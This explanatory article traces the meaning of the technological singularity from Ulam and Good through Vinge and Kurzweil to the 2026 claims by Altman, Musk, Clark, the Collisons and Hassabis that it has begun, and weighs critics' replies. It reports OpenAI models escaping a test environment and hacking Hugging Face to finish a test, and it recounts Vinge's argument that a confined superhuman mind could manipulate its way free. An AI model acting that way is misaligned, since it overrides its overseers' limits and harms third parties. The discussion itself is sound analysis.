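# The Technological Singularity and Whether It Has Arrived

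## What "singularity" has meant, from 1958 to the present debate

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human capacities and change outpaces people's ability to predict or control it. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly in science fiction and by a small circle of mathematicians, programmers and futurists. It became general news in July 2026, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). By December, he was instead saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

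Nobody can check a claim that the singularity has arrived without first deciding what the word means. At different times since the 1950s, writers have used it to mean that machines would become more intelligent than people, that machines would start improving themselves, that the future would become impossible to forecast, or that people would lose the power to steer events. A writer can accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

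### Ulam's report of von Neumann

Accounts of the term usually start with *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing and died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. History seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

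That one sentence is the only record of the remark, and it concerns technology in general, not thinking machines. Ulam did not date the conversation or say which of the two men chose the word. Both were mathematicians, and in mathematics an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. If either man had this technical meaning in mind, the claim was that the trend so far gives no clue to what happens at the singularity. Later accounts have made the remark seem more definite than it is. *Technological singularity*, an encyclopedia entry (Sheposh, 2024), says von Neumann used the term in 1958, a year after his death.

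### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers starting with a machine whose latent intelligence matched a small lizard's. For many times the money, they could probably build one to match a human baby, and for a little more, one to match "the baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, meaning one far faster than any before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he wrote, people would get machines that retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted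 humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its lasting form. An ultraintelligent machine, by his definition, can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps:

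1. A machine more intelligent than any human is better than any human at designing machines.
2. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans could design.
3. Humans designed the first such machine. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each of its successors.

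If each machine uses its ability to design a more intelligent one, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers distinguished three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he defined as AI as far above the best human as the best human is above a mouse. Most writers now use looser terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

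Chalmers noted that the argument assumes intelligence exists and that people and machines can be compared on it. Anyone who denies this can reject even the first step. He also limited the conclusion to a world without "defeaters", such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to stop. The four steps don't specify the size of each improvement. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, the machines would keep improving forever but never pass a certain level. Formal models of runaway growth deal with this possibility.

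There is also a gap between Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity, and his argument, which depends only on the ability to design machines. A system that was superb at AI research but mediocre at diplomacy or poetry could start the process he described without being ultraintelligent in his sense.

Good is best known for calling the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humanity need ever make. He added the condition, which Chalmers left out when quoting the passage, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good therefore treated loss of control as a possible danger of an intelligence explosion, not as part of its definition. Despite this danger, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

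### Vinge and the essence of the event

Good wrote of an explosion, and the name "singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is from a short piece Vinge published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called the piece his "first in-print fling" at the subject. In *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This was partly a professional problem for him, because a novelist who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

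In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, Vinge explained how he differed from von Neumann. Both had pictured an unknowable future, but Vinge attributed it to technology creating something smarter than humans, after which the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The order of events he described matters for the present argument. He expected technology first to create entities with greater than human intelligence. Progress would then be much more rapid because these entities would drive it, and he saw no reason why it would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He compared this to evolution, in which natural selection tests designs slowly in the world. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads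 and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, and a superhuman mind would run them faster still.

Vinge wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb, so even a dramatic acceleration of ordinary invention would not count. Yet later in the same paper, imagining a world in which computer hardware stalls, he called the "intellectual runaway" the essence. Vinge plainly thought that a runaway was bound to follow once superhuman intelligence existed, which makes the two statements compatible. A reader who is less sure has to choose whether superhuman intelligence or the runaway defines the singularity.

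He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity. The interface between computer and user might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Only the first route produces a superhuman mind that is entirely a machine. The second and third include people as working parts, and the fourth improves people directly.

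Vinge took the mixed routes seriously, calling them intelligence amplification. He thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems have already been solved. In 1993 he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010), open with technology that lets people "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans. He ends them by suggesting that machines may never overcome some of their deficiencies compared with biological life, and that humans would remain useful as an "all-purpose backup".

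He also used "greater than human" in two senses: weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality running very fast, and strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

Vinge disagreed with Good about control. An ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool, he argued, than humans are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers and examine their results safely. Vinge replied with a thought experiment in which a person is shut in a house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time,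 the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He thought rules built into the mind itself would fail too, since rules strict enough to be safe would leave the device less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. One can dispute these arguments that control would fail, as Drexler would have, and still accept Vinge's account of what the singularity is.

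#### Dates and symptoms

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint with comments from 2003, kept this range, as did the 2010 talk. Two other forecasts, both recorded by Chalmers, have failed. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, predicted in 1996 that a singularity would come by 2021. These failed dates count against the methods behind them, chiefly the extrapolation of hardware trends, and much less against the argument from machine design, which contains no dates.

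Vinge also named symptoms that people should see beforehand:

- Automation would take over higher and higher level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to a small and shrinking elite and technological unemployment finally became real.
- Ideas would spread ever faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. He felt that the lead time for a new idea had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months.
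- The difficulty that science-fiction writers had in seeing past the near future would reach other creative fields.
- The notion of the singularity would itself loom larger over human affairs until it became a commonplace.

None of these is strong evidence by itself. The Internet would have sped up the spread of ideas even if no superhuman mind were coming, and Vinge conceded that the eighteen months might only reflect his own imagination failing with age. Wide discussion of a singularity also doesn't show that the idea is right. Vinge's signs that a singularity will never come are more useful. Hardware performance would level off because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". In 2003 he added what he by then considered the strongest argument against the singularity, which was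 that even with enough computing power, people might never learn to organise software to behave in a superhuman way.

### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity and dated it to 2045. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected nonbiological intelligence to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then far exceed it, but he called this "just the precursor" to the singularity. Machines with access to their own design would then improve themselves in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. He expected the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. According to the summary of his book in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the early 2030s would not qualify because events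 by then would not have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough. Sheposh's entry nevertheless attributes to Kurzweil the view he had rejected, that the singularity is the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, moved the emphasis further toward people, using the word for the event in which humans merge with AI. He expected a program to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, meaning that its text conversation would be indistinguishable from a human's. He thought such a program would by then be far beyond the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this to pass. During the 2030s, people would connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. The singularity would follow by 2045, about sixteen years after AI matched humans, when people would have extended their minds many millions of times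 over.

Kurzweil based the forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier, so the technology's price falls exponentially. He calculated that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. In 2010, Chalmers had doubted that such figures were much help in predicting the arrival of AI, because he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

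Kurzweil also made the term less threatening. He used it as a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend so large a change, and he denied that anything would become infinite. He wrote that people would enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt during the transition, and that AI would extend humanity rather than compete with it.

### The definitions in use in 2026

The present dispute is mostly about language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a task in many steps. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter explained how these systems work in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), a reply to Altman's announcement. They wrote that the weights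 stay fixed while a model is running, and that making the model smarter takes another round of training.

Riemer and Peter began by claiming that the term "has a precise meaning". They credited Vinge with defining the singularity, in 1993, as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, accelerating in a way that humans can neither predict nor control. Their test therefore required a system both to exceed human intelligence and to undergo recursive self-improvement, repeatedly building more capable successors with little or no human help. They argued that today's AI does neither.

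The test is reasonable. It is close to what Chalmers called the core sense of the term, and Vinge's remark about the intellectual runaway lends it some support. But it is stricter than Vinge's own definition, in which the singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which may be partly human, and further self-improvement follows. The objection that a model cannot rewrite its own weights counts directly against a singularity defined as self-improvement, but under Vinge's main definition it counts only against what he expected to happen next. Riemer and Peter also objected that humans and machines do not belong on a single scale of intelligence, which, if true, would count against Vinge's definition as well.

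Journalists have defined the term more loosely. Sanders, writing for *Newsweek*, described a hypothetical turning point at which AI advances so rapidly that it "transcends human control and comprehension". Sanders then described self-improvement as a process that people often treat as a precursor of the singularity or as another name for it, and added that no agreed threshold exists. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* gave a much weaker definition, the moment at which AI becomes better than humans at generating results. This doesn't specify which results or which humans, so on a narrow enough reading the chess computer Deep Blue met the definition in 1997, when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

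### Four senses of the word

Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted believers in the singularity into three schools. Kurzweil's school of accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so one can predict when milestones will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours make the future unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion school, which Yudkowsky traced to Good and counted himself in, holds that using intelligence to improve intelligence creates a feedback loop. He observed that the three schools support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, anyone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools.

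Chalmers distinguished three senses of "singularity", from loose to strict. In the loose sense, it is ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strictest sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that AIs design computers, run on the computers they design, and take two years to double their speed. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings could happen within four years. Chalmers noted that physical limits rule this out, though they might still allow speeds far beyond the human.

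For judging whether a singularity has arrived, it helps to ask of each writer which of four things must be true.

| Writer | AI exceeds humans | AI improves itself | The future becomes unpredictable | Change escapes human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam | No | No | Implied | Not mentioned |
| Good (on the intelligence explosion) | Yes, in every intellectual activity | Yes | No | No, a danger to avoid |
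| Vinge | Yes, though people may be part of the superhuman mind | Expected result | Yes | Expected result |
| Kurzweil | Yes, but not sufficient | Yes in 2005; merger with people is central in 2024 | Only for unenhanced people | No |
| Chalmers (core sense) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Riemer and Peter | Yes | Yes | Expected result | Expected result |
| Sanders | Not stated | Possible route | Yes | Yes |
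| The Jerusalem Post | Yes, in results | No | No | No |

Some of the four can occur without the others. Good's docile machine exceeds people and improves itself while people stay in charge. An AI that outdid every human, but whose successors still took human engineers years to build, would meet Vinge's main definition but not Chalmers's. In December, Altman warned that things people cannot understand "may also be harder for us to control", which links unpredictability to loss of control only as a possibility.

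Unpredictability is the hardest of the four to define. Vinge told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University, that he chose the word because things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point. In Yudkowsky's version of the strong argument for this, a person would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. But a weak player could still predict that Deep Blue would win, so it is possible to be fairly confident about where a superior mind's methods lead without knowing what they are. Vinge himself went on to discuss what the years after the singularity might be like.

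Writers also disagree about whether the singularity is a moment or a period. In 2003 Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft one that takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Kurzweil called the singularity "a future period" in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006). Altman said in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity", which makes the most sense if the singularity is a long period. In that case it could already have begun even if most of what Vinge and Kurzweil described were still decades away.

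## The view that the singularity has begun

Altman was one of several technology leaders who said in 2026 that the singularity was under way. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, had been saying so since January. Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, said the same to their investors in August, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said it to an audience of economists and officials in October. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said it was slightly further off. All of them described the singularity as a period that the world enters gradually, but they differed on what distinguishes it from the years before.

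### Altman's smooth curve

The fullest statement of the gradual view is Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, before any of these declarations. Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He admitted that little looked different, as robots were not walking the streets and people still died of disease. But he wrote that AI companies had built systems "smarter than people in many ways", and he thought the scientific insights behind them had been the hard part.

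Sam Altman argued that progress in AI would speed up further progress. Scientists were already reporting that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and AI researchers could use the same tools to build better AI. He expected income from AI to pay for more data centres, and thought robots might later run the whole supply chain for making more robots, from mines to factories. Altman called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since no AI system was yet updating its own code unaided.

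He also explained why people living through this might barely notice. They get used to each advance and start asking for the next one, so they are soon disappointed that a machine that writes a beautiful paragraph can't write a beautiful novel. Exponential growth also "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve.

Altman's point about the curve is correct, but it makes it hard for him to say when the singularity began. Suppose AI's abilities double every year. Ten years from now they will be about a thousand times what they are today, and ten years ago they were about a thousandth. The same is true at every date, so the curve looked just as steep from 1995 as it did from 2025. Because no point on such a curve marks a beginning, dating the start of a singularity requires either a rise in the growth rate or a level, such as human ability, that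 matters for a separate reason. Altman's self-feeding loops could raise the growth rate if they are strong enough.

In July 2026, Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* that "this is the moment" he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch "in a very not-serious way", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. ABC News took him to mean that AI could now improve itself, though none of the remarks it quoted mention self-improvement. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to complete the test. This timing encouraged dramatic readings of his remarks.

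By December, Altman had moved the date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reported him as saying that "the SF crowd", meaning San Francisco's technologists, was right to think we are on the eve of the singularity. In the same interview he asked how people are supposed to live through it, now that AI can make discoveries "at this incredible rate". He expected the next generation of models, given enough computing power and data, to invent things that were previously impossible to invent, perhaps including nanobots and space elevators. He therefore now uses the word to mean a rate of discovery, and he thinks the fastest period is still ahead.

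### Musk's point of no return

Musk has used the word "singularity" more often and less consistently than anyone else. In January 2026, as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, he said on the podcast *Moonshots* that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reported that he compared it to an event horizon and called it "a point of no return". At the end of the month, he reacted to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another. He wrote that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity", adding that humanity was using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Fortune, 2026). The remark about the Sun suggests that he meant a period with a very distant end.

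In the summer he gave a different reason, writing that "AI is already superhuman at many things" and so "We are in the Singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. On 22 November he went further, announcing that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". The same day he welcomed people to the singularity because Tesla's new self-driving software was supposedly 25 times safer. Both November posts appear in a news item that srmanuel (2026) copied to an online forum in *Welcome to the Singularity*.

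These are separate claims. Being superhuman at many things falls well short of superintelligence, which covers nearly every intellectual field. A car that drives more safely than people do doesn't necessarily speed up AI research or make the future harder to foresee. Neither claim shows that people can no longer turn back, which is how Musk defined the singularity in January.

### Clark, the Collisons and the pace of change

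Clark gave the most explicit definition in his Per Jacobsson lecture on 17 October, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He published the text in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as AI drastically speeding up scientific and technical progress as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up. He believed that 2026 had produced convincing evidence that this had begun.

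Clark's argument started from a trend familiar to economists. For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while the productivity of research has fallen, as though ideas were getting harder to find. AI that does part of a researcher's work could change that. Clark pointed to AI's contributions to mathematics, to viruses and drug candidates that scientists had designed with AI, and to AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He thought these examples mattered more together because they all draw on the same technology. If he is right, an improvement to one model can speed up many sciences at once. In 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile, Clark compares the world's roughly ten million researchers today with the billion virtual ones it might one day have.

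Clark quoted Vinge in support, but the passage he quoted begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, and the speed follows from that. Clark treats the speed itself as the singularity, even if people are still driving much of the progress. He also does not require AI to build its own successors. In May, Clark (2026) was already asking in *Import AI 458* how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity", while expecting that an AI able to develop its successor might arrive within two years. Anthropic, his own company, wrote of full recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet."

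The Collisons' definition is the most modest. The letter of 19 August from Stripe (2026) called the singularity a "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", but the brothers "decided that January 1st marked the beginning" and had run the company on that basis since. They distanced themselves from millenarian forecasts. They had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", above all in the rate at which people start companies, and had chosen to take it seriously. The word "decided" presents the date as a working assumption. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported it as a finding, quoting the brothers as writing that the world "had entered the singularity" on that date.

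The Collisons wrote that the world was becoming harder to predict, which is close to Chalmers's loose sense of "singularity" as rapid and unpredictable technological change. They didn't claim that AI exceeds human intelligence or improves itself.

### Hassabis's foothills

Hassabis took a position between these declarations and outright denial. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". McDowell (2026) published a conversation at Stanford University a few days later in which Hassabis explained the phrase. He described AGI as a technology, which he expected in 2030, give or take a year. He used "the singularity" to mean the period around its arrival, which he thought would be different enough to count as a new human era. He estimated that the effect would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and would arrive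 ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century.

He said that AI agents had become useful in people's work in 2026 and that several technologies had come together sooner than he expected, but that "it's just the beginnings". In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that there had so far been only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make human engineers much more productive. He also admitted choosing his words to be "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to start preparing.

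Hassabis's definition varies slightly. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the singularity "means the era that we're in", which sounds as if the era has already started. The Stanford version is clearer, and by it, the world in 2026 is at the edge of the period and years away from its central event.

### Why a singularity might feel ordinary

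Together, these statements make a stronger case than any one of them alone. Large technological changes arrive in pieces, and people adjust to each piece before the next one comes. Nobody should therefore expect a day when life suddenly becomes unrecognisable, and the fact that people still commute and cook dinner is no objection to the view. The relevant measure is how fast discoveries, products and companies are appearing compared with the past, and people who hold this view say the pace was faster in 2026.

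The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports a comparison by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, that supports the second step. A person who falls into a black hole crosses its event horizon, the boundary from inside which nothing can return. The person is then cut off from the rest of the universe, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before". This is sound physics for a large enough black hole, because nothing at the boundary marks the crossing. Humanity could likewise fail to notice when it passes the point at which some outcome becomes inevitable.

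The black hole comparison rebuts the argument that we would surely have noticed a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one has begun, because a person far from any black hole also notices no change. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, so they can tell a traveller who feels nothing that the crossing has happened, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological change. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He said that today's AI doesn't go on learning from experience, so using it is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

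In a black hole, the singularity lies deeper than the event horizon. A traveller who has crossed the horizon is bound to reach the singularity but hasn't done so yet. On this reading, humanity was past the horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in December 2026, so Altman's first and latest statements are compatible. His July statement that we are "in" the singularity doesn't fit. Musk, by contrast, puts the singularity at the horizon.

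The event horizon is also the hardest part of the picture to defend, since it implies that nobody can turn back. According to Sanders, Altman said in December that he was not very confident that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong, and that "we are going to need limits" on how fast and how far it may go. Limits make sense only if people can still impose them. One could reply that stopping is possible in principle but that competition makes it very unlikely. Clark said something like this in May, when he called a coordinated slowdown probably desirable and described companies and countries as too locked in rivalry to manage one. But governments have sometimes overcome political rivalries, so rivalry does not make turning back impossible, as an event horizon would.

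Altman's smooth curve bears on whether the change is gradual, not on whether it ends well. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

### What Stripe's figures show

Stripe's is the only one of these declarations to rest mainly on economic data. Stripe handles payments equal to almost 2% of the world's economic output, so it sees a lot of companies early. Kahn obtained three figures from the company, all describing changes that began in January 2026:

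- The number of businesses incorporating through Atlas, a Stripe service that helps people set up companies in the US state of Delaware, more than doubled.
- New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% on the year before, the largest jump in its history.
- The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business of the 2025 intake had earned at the same stage.

The typical new company earned more than before, and this third figure makes the other two more impressive. If AI had merely made it easy to set up companies that never sell anything, one would expect the typical newcomer to earn less.

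Still, Stripe's data cover only its own customers, not the whole economy. The Collisons acknowledged in their letter that businesses on Stripe outgrow the economy partly through "selection effects", since innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe, and partly because Stripe keeps improving its products. They also reported that 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of 50 leading AI companies use it. An AI investment boom would therefore show up early and strongly at Stripe, even if the rest of the economy had not changed. MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen* compares the letter with the record of Adyen, a rival payments company. If a turning point in the whole economy had caused Stripe's growth, its rivals should have benefited too. A gap between them suggests that they serve different kinds of customers.

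Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census Bureau data, which found that the formation of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. This national increase is substantial but far smaller than the doubling at Atlas. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. Layoffs could also have contributed, because people who lose a job often start working for themselves, and ABC News reported thousands of job cuts that employers blamed on AI. In that case AI would still be the cause, but the new firms would partly be a sign of distress.

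The rise in revenue also has more than one possible explanation. A new company that resells access to an AI model may take in a lot of money but pass most of it to the model's owner. If the 2026 intake contains more of these companies, its median revenue would rise even if its profits did not.

Even if AI caused the entire increase, Stripe's figures would show only that AI has made it much easier to start a business and earn money from it, as cheap computers and the web did earlier. The figures support the Collisons' claim that long-run trends bent in 2026, but not the stronger claims of Musk or Altman. One year is also too short to show whether the bend will last.

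### The speakers' interests

Nearly everyone who says that the singularity has begun stands to gain if people believe it. Musk said it as xAI raised $20 billion. The Collisons said it in the letter that announced Stripe's largest acquisition, of OpenRouter, a company that directs developers' requests to different AI models. They also used the claim to explain why Stripe benefits from staying private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this suggests investors will wait indefinitely for a stock-market listing. 凤凰网 reported that Forbes estimated Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion in September. Hassabis, speaking about the industry in general, suggested that the public may be detecting "ulterior motives", such as raising money, in some of its messages.

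Musk also has a poor record of predictions. Electrek (2026) noted that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 passed without it.

Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, and the people who run AI companies see unreleased systems that nobody else can. Their interests also differ. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has gained as much from the AI boom as anyone, yet The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Some of the speakers have also said things that could cost them money. Altman, a self-described "natural-born tech accelerationist", called for limits on his own industry, and Clark wrote of being clear about his "culpability" for what AI may do. These statements are some evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker than it looks, because Altman wants common limits that would also bind OpenAI's competitors,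 and warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control is also a way to advertise it.

The objection is therefore strongest for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as the comparison of Stripe's 2025 and 2026 customers and Clark's statement that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. It is weaker for published proofs, which readers can check without trusting the company that produced them.

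### Whether anyone has defined it

Soon after Altman's July interview, the scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, made a different complaint in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives had said what they meant by "singularity". He tried several meanings and argued that the world had not reached an age of abundance, humans had not merged with machines, and AI had not become Good's ultraintelligent machine. People could still see some way into the future, he argued, and could "perfectly well shut this stuff off".

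This was a fair criticism of Altman, but less fair to Musk, who had spoken in January of a point of no return, and to Hassabis, who had described an era around the arrival of AGI. Marcus did allow that Hassabis's "foothills" was "safer". The Collisons and Clark gave their definitions later. FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* derided the Collisons' "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty", but the Collisons had said that the term was fuzzy and that they were deciding how to run a company.

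The six prominent people who seem to agree that the singularity has begun or is close do not all mean the same thing by the word, though Kahn and others have reported their views together as one body of opinion. Musk means that AI has overtaken people and that there is no going back, Clark means that science is speeding up, and the Collisons mean that business trends have shifted. Someone could consistently accept the Collisons' claim, doubt Clark's and reject Musk's. Their shared use of the word therefore adds little to the evidence for any one of the claims.

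### Whether the claim could turn out false

Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed a problem with Altman's version. If the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, then each new AI ability could count as another sign that it has arrived. The absence of visible upheaval can't count against the theory, because the theory predicts it. Only the pace of change is left to test, so the claim can be proven wrong only if its holders name a measure of that pace and stick to it.

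The Collisons and Altman disagree about how the singularity should affect economic growth, which would otherwise be the obvious way to test whether it has begun. The Collisons expect a vast expansion and invite their investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times today's. Altman told interviewers in December that AI is so deflationary that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of economic output, "may go down" even as life gets much better. He may be right, since GDP counts what people pay and AI could make many things nearly free. But GDP can't be used to test the theory if both a rise and a fall would fit it.

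Clark's claims are easier to prove wrong. His lecture implies that the long decline in research productivity should stop and then reverse, which economists can measure. In May he also published a forecast that by April 2027 a team of people and an AI system would make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize. He predicted that there would be autonomous companies with revenues in the tens of millions of dollars in November 2027, and that AI systems would design their own successors without help by December 2028. One missed date would prove little, but if most of them passed without the predicted results, it would be hard to maintain that science had entered a new era in 2026.

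Another reason nobody can settle the matter yet is that saying something has begun is partly a prediction about what comes next. Economists often identify the first month of a recession only long afterwards, when they can see that the decline continued. Hassabis's remark was likewise about what people would realise when they looked back in ten years. If AI progress stalled in 2027 and the rates of new companies and discoveries fell back to their old levels, 2026 would have been a burst of invention rather than the start of the singularity.

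## The view that it has not arrived because people still run AI

Some critics don't think anyone has to wait for hindsight. They argue that AI still depends on people to work at all, and that this is enough to show that the singularity hasn't begun. As a syllogism, the argument goes:

1. The singularity requires AI that no longer needs people.
2. Current AI needs people.
3. So the singularity has not arrived.

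The argument is valid only if "needs people" means the same in both premises, and it is easy to let the meaning slip. Nobody doubts that people run the power stations that supply AI, so in that sense the second premise is true. It is much less obvious that a singularity has to wait until machines run the power stations too. AI currently depends on people in at least four ways:

- Direction dependence is AI's need for people to set its goals. An agent repairs the checkout page of a shop's website because somebody at the shop asked it to.
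- Training dependence is its need for people to train it. If a company wants a model that is fluent in a new programming language, its staff collect examples and start a training run.
- Checking dependence is its need for people to verify its work. An agent can write a thousand lines of code in minutes, but an engineer may have to read them before the company dares to use them.
- Supply dependence is its need for people to provide power, chips and repair. When a cooling pump fails in a data centre, a technician replaces it.

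### How the critics put it

The writer Faisal Hoque says in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that a feedback loop is beginning to form in AI development, but that it is "built, directed, and gated by human beings".

Riemer and Peter make the most detailed case in their University of Sydney article. They grant that models help to improve AI systems by generating training data, adjusting prompts and writing the software around a model. But they argue that each improvement happens inside a loop of training or engineering that people started, and that each new training run needs data that people have curated, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. They also deny that a model has goals of its own, since even an agent's goal "has to be stored outside the model", and software feeds it back in at every step.

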